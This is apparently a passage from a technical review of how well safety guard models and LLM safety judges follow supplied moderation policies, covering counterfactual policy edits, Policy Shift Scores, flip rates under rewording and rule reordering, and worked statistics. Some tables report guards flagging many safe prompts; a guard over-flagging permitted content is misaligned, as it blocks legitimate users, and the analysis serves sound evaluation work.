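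The text may also be too vague to decide the case. To check, several people can label the disputed items from the written policy, without seeing the dataset's labels or the guard's verdicts. *CoPE* required agreement of at least 0.9 between raters before accepting a policy for training. If raters reach that level and agree with the guard, the policy text is clear and the evaluator can look for a pattern in the dataset's labels. If they disagree among themselves, the evaluator needs to revise the text before concluding that the guard is wrong.

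The audit form for *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), an image benchmark, has separate options for a wrong label, a bad policy match and ambiguity. Auditors must apply the supplied policy instead of their own preferences or a generic safety taxonomy. An audit of a text dataset could use the same options. It should include items where the guard's verdict matches the dataset's label, because both can be wrong.

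### Tuning the policy on test labels

The quickest way to improve a reconstructed policy is to run the guard, read its errors, add a rule for each kind of error, and repeat. If the errors come from the test set, this gradually fits the policy to the test labels, so the score overstates how well the policy would work on new items.

Even without writing new rules, choosing the best of several wordings inflates the score. Take ten wordings that all have a true accuracy of 80%, tested on the same 500 items. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of

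$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 0.018$$

If the ten results were independent, the best would on average come out about 1.54 standard errors too high, or 0.028. Results from the same items are correlated, so the real effect is smaller. With a correlation of 0.9, it is

$$1.54 \times 0.018 \times \sqrt{1-0.9} \approx 0.009$$

The original Llama Guard gained 0.010 in AUPRC from using OpenAI's categories. AUPRC is a different measure, but an evaluator could report a gain of similar size just by trying ten equally good wordings and keeping the one that scored highest.

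To avoid this, the evaluator can write the policy from the dataset's documentation, revise it using labelled items kept separate from the test set, and freeze it before running the test. *PolicyGuard* froze its policy before testing it on 927 prompts. Wu and colleagues set aside five examples per category for validation, which is enough to catch a broken prompt but too few to choose between similar policies.

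Revising a policy using separate labelled data is legitimate, but the guard then benefits from those labels as well as from the dataset's written definition. The fair comparison is with the same guard fine-tuned on the same labels.

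## Does the guard follow the supplied policy or its training?

Different harm policies give most content the same label. A guard that ignores the policy in its prompt and applies its default policy will therefore get many of the target dataset's labels right, so a good score with the target policy in the prompt does not show that the guard used it.

If the default and target policies give the same label to 900 of 1,000 items, a guard that ignores the policy in its prompt and applies its default policy perfectly scores 90% against the target labels. A guard that follows the supplied policy but gets 12% of the items wrong scores 88%.

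| | 900 items where the policies agree | 100 items where they differ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard A, ignores the text | 900 correct | 0 correct | 90% |
| Guard B, follows the text | 792 correct | 88 correct | 88% |

An evaluator who compared only the accuracies would choose guard A, which gets every disputed item wrong.

For a guard that makes no mistakes on the undisputed items,

$$\text{accuracy} = a + (1-a)\,f$$

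where $a$ is the share of items on which the policies agree and $f$ is the share of disputed items on which the guard follows the text. With $a = 0.9$, a gain of one point over guard A means that the guard follows the text on one disputed item in ten. With $a = 0.99$, the same gain means that it follows the text every time. The small gains that Llama Guard made on public datasets could therefore come from a guard that barely uses its policy or from policies that barely differ on those texts.

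An evaluator with labels under both the supplied policy and the guard's training policy could report accuracy on only the items where the labels differ. Public datasets rarely have two sets of labels, but an evaluator can create such items by editing the supplied policy.

### Editing the policy and keeping the content

A counterfactual policy test keeps the content fixed and edits the policy so that the correct label changes. A guard that gives the same verdict under both policies must be wrong under one of them, however well it recognises harm.

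*SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard for text and images whose developers relabel training items under edited policies, which produces four kinds of transition. The same four are useful in a test. Here they are for the invented health chatbot, whose policy has rules on illegal drugs, dosing and emergencies:

| Chatbot's reply | Edit to the policy | Correct label before | Correct label after |
|---|---|---|---|
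| "Take two of these tablets every four hours." | Delete the dosing rule | unsafe | safe |
| "Take two of these tablets every four hours." | Delete the illegal drugs rule | unsafe | unsafe |
| "Rest and drink plenty of water." | Add a rule that every reply must recommend a doctor | safe | unsafe |
| "Rest and drink plenty of water." | Add a rule against discussing refunds | safe | safe |

The edits that leave the correct label unchanged are controls. A guard may switch to "safe" when the dosing rule is removed only because a shorter policy makes it more lenient. If it switches just as often when the illegal drugs rule is removed, it isn't responding to the content of the rules.

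The guard passes only if both verdicts are correct. Otherwise, a guard that labels everything safe would get credit for the tablets reply once the dosing rule is removed.

The new label also needs checking, because another rule may still cover the reply. If the tablets were illegal, for example, the reply about them would still be unsafe under the illegal drugs rule after the dosing rule was deleted. *SingGuard* checks that each recomputed label agrees with the edited policy, and discards or revises examples that fail.

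### Deleting the rule that the content breaks

In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) ran a counterfactual test on three model setups. Two used Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose four-billion-parameter model, with and without written reasoning ("thinking"). The third used DynaGuard-8B, a guard that Hoover and colleagues trained to judge conversations by custom policies.

Each model judged the content under the full list of rules, then with no rules. For unsafe items, the researchers also ran a version that removed only the rules the content violated, which changed the correct label to "safe".

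| Model | F1, full policy | F1, no policy | Verdicts that turned to "safe" without the violated rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.9% | below 6% | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B with thinking | 55.1% | below 6% | 82% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 56.6% | below 6% | 36% |

Removing the whole policy also cut accuracy by 12 to 20 points. All three models depend on having a policy in the prompt, and without one they label almost everything safe. But this is an easy test, because a model given no rules has no violations to report. DynaGuard-8B passed it, yet kept 64% of its "unsafe" verdicts after the rules that justified them were removed. It seems to need a list of rules before it flags anything, but the specific rules on the list seem to affect its verdicts much less.

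Li and colleagues do not name the dataset behind these figures or give its size. It is probably an altered version of DynaBench, Hoover and colleagues' benchmark of conversations with custom rules, because the three F1 scores with the full policy match those Li and colleagues report for that version. Most of the accuracies their paper reports for DynaBench are multiples of 1/543, which suggests 543 items.

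Each model's accuracy and F1 together show how many unsafe items it correctly flagged. With $E$ the number of errors,

$$TP = \frac{F_1 \cdot E}{2\,(1-F_1)}$$

Qwen3-4B had an accuracy of 63.05%, or about 201 errors in 543 items, so it correctly flagged only about 37. With thinking it flagged about 117, and DynaGuard-8B flagged about 100. A verdict can turn to "safe" only if it started as "unsafe", so these are probably the items behind the percentages in the last column. The 95% intervals would then be:

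- 49% to 79% for Qwen3-4B;
- 75% to 89% for Qwen3-4B with thinking;
- 27% to 45% for DynaGuard-8B.

On these estimates, sampling error does not explain DynaGuard's low rate. The benefit of thinking is less certain because the 64% is based on so few items.

The reported loss of accuracy doesn't fit this reconstruction. If Qwen3-4B had just started calling everything safe, it would have lost at most its 37 correct flags, or 6.8 points, but the reported loss is 12 points or more. Li and colleagues say they measured accuracy "on the full set", which may include their second benchmark, GuardSet-X.

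### Did policy training make DynaGuard worse?

Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on policies has "eroded" an ability that ordinary instruction-following models retain. They also cite DynaGuard's sensitivity to the order of the rules. Their experiment can't establish that fine-tuning caused this loss, because they didn't test the model DynaGuard-8B was fine-tuned from. Qwen3-4B is a different model with half as many parameters. The original model may already have ignored deleted rules before the policy training.

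Rules that remain in the policy may also cover the content. DynaBench has an average of 13.8 rules per item and up to 91. If the annotators named only the most obvious violation, a second rule could still make the item unsafe, and a guard that kept its verdict would be right. Even a small chance of overlap adds up over a long list. With 13 remaining rules, each with a 3% chance of covering the content, about a third of the items would still be unsafe:

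$$1 - 0.97^{13} \approx 0.33$$

Li and colleagues don't report checking for overlap. But overlap should have limited how often every model switched to "safe", and Qwen3-4B with thinking enabled did so 82% of the time. Overlap therefore explains only a small part of DynaGuard's result, unless many of Qwen3-4B's switches were wrong or DynaGuard had flagged very different items.

DynaGuard may also have responded to the deletion of a rule without changing its verdict, as Llama Guard 2 did in the bank chatbot example. For example, its probability of "unsafe" could have fallen from 0.99 to 0.70. Li and colleagues published only verdicts, so we can't tell from their results whether DynaGuard ignored the deletion or gave it too little weight.

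The test also lacks a control, since Li and colleagues report no run in which they deleted a rule that the content did not violate. Qwen3-4B flagged few items to begin with, so it may switch to "safe" after almost any edit. Part of its 64% could therefore reflect a general leaning towards "safe" rather than attention to the rules.

DynaGuard-8B still applied policies more accurately overall, scoring 71.8% on the altered DynaBench, against 65.0% for Qwen3-4B with thinking and 63.1% without. This benchmark already contains counterfactual items, because Li and colleagues removed the violated rules from 30% of the unsafe examples and changed their labels. DynaGuard-8B's lead would be hard to explain if training had destroyed its ability to follow supplied policies.

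A narrower explanation fits the results better. Li and colleagues say that DynaGuard was trained on DynaBench and probably overfits to its surface form. If a model trains on many policies but never sees the same conversation labelled differently under two of them, it can do well by learning which conversations usually break a rule. That would be a gap in the training data and would not mean that policy training in general does harm.

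### The same image under five policies

Experiments on images offer the before-and-after comparison that *LPG* lacks. For SafeEditBench, the benchmark in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, human annotators labelled the same images under five policies. The most permissive, L1, allows practically everything, and the strictest, L5, forbids even a kiss. The researchers fine-tuned a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on one policy at a time and tested it on all five. They measured accuracy for L1, where every image counts as safe, and F1 for the other policies.

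| Model | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Fine-tuned on L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned on L4 | 62.7 | 14.6 | 41.0 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
| Fine-tuned on L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |

After fine-tuning on L1, the model called every image safe, whatever the policy in the prompt. So training can make a model ignore the supplied policy, at least when every training example has the same policy and the same label. Fine-tuning on L4 and L5 had mixed effects on the other policies. DynaGuard's training included many policies, so these results don't show whether it follows the supplied policy or its training.

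The first column also shows that testing with a single policy can be misleading. Llama Guard scored 100 on L1 too, but 0 on L2, L3 and L5. An evaluator who tested only L1 would have concluded that it followed an unusually permissive policy perfectly.

The researchers attribute the pattern across policies to a clash between the models' built-in ideas of safety and the written rules. By their account, models do well under the conventional policies, L3 and L4, and badly under L1 and L5. The scores support this only in part, since the untrained model did far better on L5 than on L3. F1 also rises with the share of unsafe images, which is 59% under L5. A model that called every image unsafe would have an F1 there of

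$$\frac{2 \times 0.59}{1 + 0.59} \approx 0.74$$

which is higher than the untrained model's 0.70. A high F1 on L5 may show only that the model flags most images.

The L1 result is easier to interpret. L1 permits nearly everything, but the untrained model still flagged more than half of the images when given that policy. Some of those flags may be defensible, because L1 still prohibits incitement to violence and targeted harassment.

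### PolicyShiftBench and its paired score

PolicyShiftBench, the image benchmark from *PolicyShiftGuard*, has a score designed for counterfactual pairs. It contains 265 images and 2,000 image-policy combinations, and all but three of the images are safe under some policies and unsafe under others. For example, a policy for medical settings may allow nudity in an educational picture that a family-safety policy would block.

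Each prompt contains seven policies, one for each risk category, and an image is unsafe if any of the seven blocks it. To label the images, three vision-language models first record facts about each one, such as whether it shows a real weapon or a medical context, and a majority vote settles disagreements. A program then applies each policy's rules to those facts. The annotating models never judge whether an image is acceptable, so an image's label changes only when the policy changes.

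To calculate the Policy Shift Score (PSS), the researchers group the prompts that share an image and a target risk category. Within a group $g$, they list all the pairs with opposite correct labels, $D_g$, and count the pairs on which the model gets both labels right, $C_g$. The score is the average over the $G$ groups:

$$\text{PSS} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\frac{C_g}{D_g}$$

Suppose two policies block an image and one allows it, so that each blocking policy forms a pair with the permissive one. A model that gives the right verdict under the permissive policy and only one of the blocking policies scores 1/2. A model that always gives the image the same verdict scores 0, although it gets half the verdicts in each pair right. If scoring considered only whether the verdict was "safe" or "unsafe", tossing a coin for each verdict would score 25% on average.

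The table gives averages over the benchmark's two parts. One part uses the kind of policies that *PolicyShiftGuard*'s own models were trained on, and the other uses new policies.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | PSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 50.8 | 36.1 | 4.5 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 52.2 | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.6 | 20.6 | 4.8 |
| SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B | 53.4 | 51.0 | 4.0 |
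| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 60.2 | 48.1 | 18.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with thinking | 67.2 | 52.4 | 29.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 74.2 | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1 | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a guard that writes out its reasoning, has a slightly higher F1 than GPT-5.4, but its PSS is 3.2, compared with 45.5 for GPT-5.4. All the existing guards in the table have a PSS far below what random guessing would get, which suggests that they give an image nearly the same verdict whichever policy is in the prompt.

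Some of the failures may have other causes. A model that calls an image unsafe must also name the violated category, so it can fail a pair by naming the wrong one. The prompts, which contain seven policies each, are also unlike anything in ShieldGemma 2's training.

SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B is another before-and-after case. The SafeEditBench team trained it from Qwen2.5-VL-7B by reinforcement learning on pairs of images and policies. Its F1 on PolicyShiftBench rose from 20.6 to 51.0, but its PSS is 4.0, no better than the original model's 4.8. Training made the model flag more images without making its verdicts depend more on the policy. *PolicyShiftGuard*'s own 7B model also started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and reached 72.1 after training on matched pairs, so policy training doesn't have to weaken policy-following.

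As in *LPG*, written reasoning helped. It raised Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's PSS from 18.6 to 29.8, but the average time per image rose from about 0.1 seconds to 13 seconds.

People were 89% accurate on this benchmark. The paper gives no human PSS, but if people's errors on the two halves of a pair were independent, it would be about 79% ($0.89^2$). PolicyShiftGuard-7B is not far below that.

These results are for images, and the failure rates may not carry over to text. A model can understand the policy and still miss a pair because it overlooked a licence plate in the background. The researchers found that nudity and violence were easier for many models than privacy, brand rights and regulated goods, where the decisive detail is often small. A text guard receives the whole message, although it can still misread it.

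### Evidence that models respond to the text

Other results show that policy text does change verdicts. In the Bluesky experiment, more detailed rules made the models flag fewer posts. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* reports that this brought them closer to the human annotators' rate. The models still flagged most of the posts that Bluesky had moderated, so the extra detail did not simply make them more lenient about everything.

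Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, tested models on content with five levels of severity, under strict, moderate and loose standards. They gave GPT-5 separate written criteria for each standard, and its F1 was just over 8% lower on its worst standard than on its best.

They present this as a sign of instability. But a model that ignored the criteria could easily have done worse. Half of the benchmark's items are benign, and the other four levels share the rest equally, so 50% of the items are unsafe under the strict standard, 37.5% under the moderate one and 25% under the loose one. Suppose a model applied the moderate standard perfectly every time. Its F1 would be 1.00 under the moderate standard, but

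$$\text{strict: } \frac{2 \times 0.375}{0.375 + 0.50} \approx 0.86, \qquad \text{loose: } \frac{2 \times 0.25}{0.375 + 0.25} = 0.80$$

That is a drop of 20%. GPT-5's smaller drop suggests that it adjusted to the criteria, though a model that made many other errors could also show a small drop. The results for open guards don't show whether they can follow a written policy, because Ding and colleagues adjusted those guards' thresholds rather than giving them the written criteria. Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts still fell by 19.2% between the strict and loose standards.

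Adjusting to a stricter standard is also easier than following a particular rule. A model that can judge severity in general can flag more when the policy sounds strict and less when it sounds lenient. That doesn't help it apply a rule like the advertising policy's ban on a coffin entering a furnace, which has little to do with severity. A guard can therefore adjust its overall strictness to the policy and still give the same verdict after the relevant rule is removed.

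Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested whether explicit definitions change models' verdicts on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs. Members of the communities concerned had judged whether each post used the slur in a reclaimed sense (as a sign of pride or belonging) or a derogatory one. The researchers prompted the models once with only the task and once with definitions of both uses.

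Only systems with a policy in the prompt could be steered. Even in those systems, the supplied definitions changed the models' justifications more than their decisions. The models may have understood the definitions but lacked the context to apply them. For example, the meaning of a reclaimed slur depends on who is speaking, and a definition can't provide that information.

The finding matters for policy-reasoning guards, whose written reasoning can look like proof that they used the policy. Chance and Chang compared justifications by their distinctive words, but a model can pick up new words from the prompt without changing how it decides. If a guard cites rule 4 when it flags a message, an evaluator can test whether the decision depended on that rule by deleting it, confirming that no other rule applies, and running the guard again.

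## How far do verdicts change when only the policy's wording changes?

Rewording a policy without changing its rules leaves every correct label the same, unlike the edits in a counterfactual policy test. If a guard's verdict changes, the guard is wrong under one of the two wordings. An evaluator who writes out a target policy makes many small choices, such as whether to write "must not" or "is prohibited from", or whether to put an exception before or after its rule. If those choices affect the score, part of the gain from a target policy may come from its phrasing.

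### Excess flip rate

The flip rate is the share of items whose verdict changes when something in the prompt changes. Some verdicts change even when nothing does, because language models can answer an identical prompt differently from one run to the next. This happens even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make a model always choose its most probable next token. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, therefore subtract this rerun noise:

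$$\Delta_{\text{flip}}(T) = P_{\text{flip}}(T) - P_{\text{jitter}}$$

$P_{\text{flip}}(T)$ is the flip rate after a rewrite $T$ of the policy, and $P_{\text{jitter}}$ is the flip rate between two runs of the identical prompt. The excess flip rate is $P_{\text{flip}}(T) - P_{\text{jitter}}$. If a reworded policy flips 9% of verdicts and a rerun flips 5%, the excess is 4 percentage points.

To estimate the noise, Weng and colleagues ran each original prompt three times and calculated what share of the three pairs of verdicts disagreed. If a model answers "safe" twice and "unsafe" once, two of the three pairs disagree. They averaged this share over all items.

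### Rewriting a policy without changing its rules

Weng and colleagues tested "judges", general-purpose language models that read a safety policy and the record of an AI agent's actions (its trajectory), then call the agent's behaviour safe or unsafe. Their policy has six criteria, including helping with illegal activity, facilitating fraud and sharing user data without authorization. Another model, GPT-5.4 in its thinking mode, rewrote the policy in five ways. Here are the same changes applied to the dosing rule of the invented health chatbot:

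| Change | Dosing rule | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A reply must not recommend a dose of any medicine, except as first aid for an overdose. | – |
| Sentence structure | Except as first aid for an overdose, no reply may recommend a dose of any medicine. | yes |
| Synonyms | A reply is prohibited from suggesting a dose of any medicine, except as first aid for an overdose. | yes |
| Exceptions first | Exceptions: first aid for an overdose. Rule: a reply must not recommend a dose of any medicine. | yes |
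| Weaker verb | A reply should avoid recommending a dose of any medicine, except as first aid for an overdose. | no |
| Safe cases first | A reply is safe if it leaves dosing to a doctor or gives first aid for an overdose. Other dosing advice is unsafe. | not quite |

Three annotators compared policy rewrites with the original on six dimensions: the force of the wording, the behaviour covered, the exceptions, who has to justify the action, the default verdict in uncertain cases, and how serious an action must be to count as unsafe. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three found all six unchanged. Of the rewrites meant to be equivalent, 97% passed the first time, and the model rewrote the rest until they passed.

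Some of these certified rewrites may still differ slightly in meaning. In one published example, "private information" becomes "confidential data" and "verified authorization" becomes "confirmed consent", although a court can authorize a disclosure without the person's consent. In the example that moves an exception, a ban on unauthorized sharing becomes a statement that authorized sharing "is acceptable", which the original only implied. It is also unclear how many rewrites were checked. Weng and colleagues say every equivalent rewrite in the main analysis passed, but they describe 500 annotated pairs, and three equivalent rewrites for each of 500 trajectories would make 1,500.

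The trajectories came from two public benchmarks, ASSEBench and R-Judge. GPT-5.4-mini judged 500 of them and the other models 200 to 300 each. Each model judged each of its trajectories three times with the original policy and once with each of the five rewrites.

### Results by type of rewrite

The table gives excess flip rates for the equivalent rewrites, in percent.

| Judge | Trajectories | Sentence structure | Synonyms | Exceptions first | All three | Rerun noise |
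|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 500 | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 6.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 200 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 200 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 245 | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 6.3 |

Moving the policy's exceptions to the front flipped 6.4% to 9.1% of verdicts above noise in three of the five models. In one case, an agent had republished public-health material in a blog post. DeepSeek labeled this safe in all three runs with the original policy, and again when only the policy's sentence structure changed. When the policy used synonyms or put the exceptions first, DeepSeek labeled it unsafe because the agent had not verified that it was authorized to use the material. ASSEBench's human annotators labeled this trajectory "safe" under both a strict and a lenient standard.

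Before the experiment, Weng and colleagues set 5% as the lowest excess flip rate that would matter in practice, and only Gemini's combined rate, 7.6%, exceeds it. Gemini was also most sensitive to sentence structure, at 10.4%, higher than the "up to 9.1%" in the paper's abstract. Many of its answers were malformed, and counting each of those as a flip would raise its combined rate to 26.6%.

Weng and colleagues may subtract too much noise for the noisier judges. They appear to compare each reworded verdict with the majority of the three original runs, but they measure noise between single runs, which are less stable than a majority. If a judge calls a trajectory unsafe in 10% of runs, two single runs will disagree 18% of the time, but a new run will disagree with the majority of three only about 12% of the time. In general, the right amount to subtract is between half of the published noise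 and all of it. GPT-5.4-mini's excess could therefore be anywhere from 1.1% to 4.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from −0.8% to 2.4%, before accounting for sampling error. Subtracting too much could also explain the negative values, since rewording a prompt should not make a model more consistent than repeating it does.

Weng and colleagues repeated the test later with the same policy, on a third benchmark (ATBench), and with a second policy that they structured differently. Each cell gives the excess flip rate for all equivalent rewrites together, then for moved exceptions alone.

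| Judge | Main test | Later repeat | ATBench | Second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.1 / 2.7 | 1.9 / 2.7 | −0.9 / −0.5 | 6.1 / 6.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 / 6.4 | 2.8 / 5.7 | 1.9 / 4.6 | 0.5 / 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5 / 9.1 | 4.0 / 9.5 | 3.0 / 4.1 | 4.3 / 7.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.6 / 6.6 | 3.2 / 2.8 | 1.7 / 1.8 | 1.9 / 2.1 |

DeepSeek was sensitive to moved exceptions in every column. Gemini's combined rate fell by more than half in the later repeat, perhaps because Google had updated the model in between. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest rate of these four under the original policy and the highest under the second, so a model's flip rate under one policy does little to predict its sensitivity to the wording of another.

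Even text with no bearing on the rules changed some verdicts. When Weng and colleagues added version numbers and review notes to the policy, 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts changed, including changes due to noise. Of the 43 changes, 35 were from safe to unsafe. An evaluator who copies a target policy from a company's website should probably remove the revision history first.

### Do judges react as strongly to rewording as to a new standard?

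Weng and colleagues conclude that judges react to meaningful policy changes and to rewording "with comparable strength" and cannot distinguish between them. To test meaningful changes, they wrote a strict and a lenient policy with the same six categories. The strict policy uses "must not" and includes an instruction to choose "unsafe" when in doubt, while the lenient one uses "should avoid" and includes an instruction to lean towards "safe".

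| Judge | Verdicts flipped from strict to lenient | Minus rerun noise | Excess flips, equivalent rewrites | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 54.7% | 1.1% | 50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 31.3% | 3.6% | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 65.5% | 3.5% | 19 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 33.9% | 7.6% | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 52.7% | −0.8% | – |

The ratios are rough because the two tests used different samples of trajectories, but none is close to 1. Even compared with each judge's most disruptive equivalent rewrite instead of the combined rate, the change of standard flipped at least three times as many verdicts. The direction of the flips also differed. When the policy changed from strict to lenient, 515 of the 516 flips went from unsafe to safe.

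Smaller changes of meaning support the claim better. Above noise, a weaker verb flipped 4.9% of Claude Haiku's verdicts and 6.1% of Gemini's, and putting safe cases first flipped 6.8% and 9.7%. Equivalent rewrites flipped verdicts at similar rates in both models. But the annotators found no change of meaning in 30% of the rewrites meant to make these smaller changes. A weaker verb should also leave most verdicts unchanged, since an agent that plainly commits fraud is unsafe whether the policy says "must not" or "should avoid". Similar flip rates therefore don't show that a judge confuses changes of meaning with equivalent rewrites.

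The strict-to-lenient test also raises doubt about how precisely the judges apply a standard. ASSEBench gives each trajectory one human label under a strict standard and another under a lenient one, and Weng and colleagues call a trajectory clear when the two agree. The four smaller judges changed their verdicts on 30% to 68% of the clear trajectories. These changes aren't necessarily errors, because the benchmark's standards differ from the two policies, but they suggest that the instruction to lean one way in doubtful cases affected many cases that people did not find doubtful.

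### Flips on clear cases

Weng and colleagues call a flip unreasonable if it follows an equivalent rewrite of the policy and the trajectory is clear. By their count, 18% to 43% of the flips in the four smaller judges were unreasonable, as were 31% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. They treat the range as an upper bound because some rewrites move an exception to the front, which may draw attention to an obligation even though the order of clauses implies no priority. Without those rewrites, the range is 15% to 34%.

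These percentages are shares of flips, so they depend on the design of the test as well as on the judge. For Claude Haiku and DeepSeek, 100 of the 150 ASSEBench trajectories were clear, and three of the five rewrites were equivalent. If flips fell evenly across all combinations, the unreasonable share would be

$$\frac{100}{150} \times \frac{3}{5} = 40\%$$

however rare the flips were. DeepSeek's 43% is about what even spreading would produce, and Claude Haiku's 31% is lower. GPT-5.6 Sol had no measurable excess flips, so its 31% probably consists mostly of rerun noise. Even so, it lowers the model's Policy Invariance Score, Weng and colleagues' summary of all their tests, to 0.54 out of 1, a result they label "Fragile".

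On clear trajectories, the excess flip rate was 2.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3% for Claude Haiku, 3.7% for DeepSeek and 6.5% for Gemini (leaving out malformed answers). For the first three, the rates on ambiguous trajectories were similar, between 3.3% and 4.0%, so an evaluator can't avoid the problem by leaving out disputed items.

### Why accuracy can stay the same while verdicts flip

Suppose a guard judges $n$ items under two equivalent wordings. Each item has one correct label, safe or unsafe, so every flip either turns a correct verdict into a wrong one or a wrong verdict into a correct one. Let $a$ be the number of verdicts that became wrong and $b$ the number that became correct. Then

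$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{a+b}{n}, \qquad \text{change in accuracy} = \frac{b-a}{n}$$

and since neither number is negative,

$$|\text{change in accuracy}| \le \text{flip rate}$$

The change in accuracy equals the flip rate only if all the flips go the same way. Otherwise they partly cancel. Here are four possible outcomes for 1,000 items, an initial accuracy of 80% and 90 flips:

| Became wrong | Became correct | Flip rate | Accuracy after rewording |
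|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | 9% | 71% |
| 50 | 40 | 9% | 79% |
| 45 | 45 | 9% | 80% |
| 0 | 90 | 9% | 89% |

An evaluator who saw only the third row's accuracy would conclude that the wording made no difference, even though it would have changed the verdict for 90 users.

If verdicts flipped at random, 80% of the flips would make a correct verdict wrong, and accuracy would fall by 5.4 points. But flips probably concentrate on items near the guard's threshold, where it is right only slightly more often than wrong. Flips that correct errors should therefore offset more of the flips that introduce them, and accuracy should fall by less.

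Unlike accuracy, F1 can change by more than the flip rate when unsafe items are rare. Suppose 70 of 1,000 prompts (7%) are unsafe, as in ToxicChat. A guard that catches 50 of them and wrongly flags 20 safe prompts has an F1 of 100/140 = 0.71. If a new wording makes it flag 20 more safe prompts, the flip rate is 2% and accuracy falls by 2 points, but F1 falls to 100/160 = 0.63. Flip rates don't limit changes in AUPRC, which depends only on how the guard ranks the items.

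### Shuffling the rules

Reordering a policy's rules should also not change the verdict, unless the policy gives rules priority by position. Li and colleagues tested this on 2,000 items from GuardSet-X, a benchmark of policy violations, with the rules in their original order, in reverse order and in random order.

| Model | Accuracy, original order | Average accuracy, changed order | Items with a consistent verdict |
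|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.60% | 72.83% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with thinking | 77.25% | 77.68% | 89.1% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.70% | 67.07% | 65.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.65% | 74.23% | 86.7% |

DynaGuard-8B lost 7.4 points when only the order of the rules changed. It leads Qwen3-4B (with thinking) by 4.4 points with the original order but trails it by 3.5 with the changed order.

The standard deviations that Li and colleagues publish for the last column are exactly what any column of zeros and ones with these averages would have. The researchers take the size of the deviations as a sign that many verdicts flip arbitrarily, but it shows only that they scored each item as consistent or not, presumably by whether its verdict was the same in every order.

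On that reading, DynaGuard changed its verdict at least once on about 13% of items. Its accuracy fell by 7.4 points, so at least 78% of the verdicts that differed from those under the original order must have gone from correct to wrong. DynaGuard evidently works better with the original order, although the results don't show why.

When the order changed, the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B with thinking rose by only 0.4 points, but about 11% of its items changed verdict in at least one order. Average accuracy stayed nearly the same because changes from wrong to right roughly offset changes from right to wrong. The model was still more consistent with written reasoning than without it. GuardReasoner-3B, a guard that also writes out its reasoning, was the least consistent of the four and became more accurate when the order changed.

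Li and colleagues don't report how much verdicts vary when this test is rerun with the same wording. They ran the models at temperature zero on their own hardware, where such noise is often low, but a long chain of reasoning gives small differences between runs more chances to change the verdict. Some of the 11% for Qwen3-4B with thinking may therefore be noise.

### Guard models and chat datasets

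Weng and colleagues tested general-purpose models on agent trajectories, so their excess flip rates don't show how Llama Guard's verdicts on ToxicChat would change if the policy were reworded. Nobody seems to have published a test with certified policy rewrites for Llama Guard, ShieldGemma or gpt-oss-safeguard.

A dedicated guard could be more or less sensitive to wording. It may handle other phrasings poorly if it was trained on a fixed prompt format. But a guard whose verdicts didn't depend on the policy text would have no excess flips, and DynaGuard-8B kept most of its "unsafe" verdicts even after Li and colleagues removed the violated rules. A low excess flip rate is therefore good only if the guard also changes its verdict when the rule itself changes.

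The closest test on chat data is small. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) gave four general-purpose models a reworded moderation instruction on three datasets of about 200 items each, half of them harmful. Two of the datasets, WildGuard and XSTest, contain chatbot prompts, and XSTest's safe prompts resemble dangerous ones. The table shows results on these two datasets for three of the models, with accuracies calculated from Hu's error rates.

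| Model | Dataset | Safe items flagged, before → after | Harmful items missed, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | XSTest | 97% → 49% | 0% → 1% | 51.5% → 75.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | WildGuard | 68% → 45% | 21% → 24% | 55.5% → 65.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | XSTest | 34% → 35% | 0% → 0% | 83.0% → 82.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | WildGuard | 25% → 30% | 12% → 7% | 81.5% → 81.5% |
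| Qwen2.5-7B | XSTest | 21% → 24% | 0% → 0% | 89.5% → 88.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | WildGuard | 12% → 13% | 27% → 30% | 80.5% → 78.5% |

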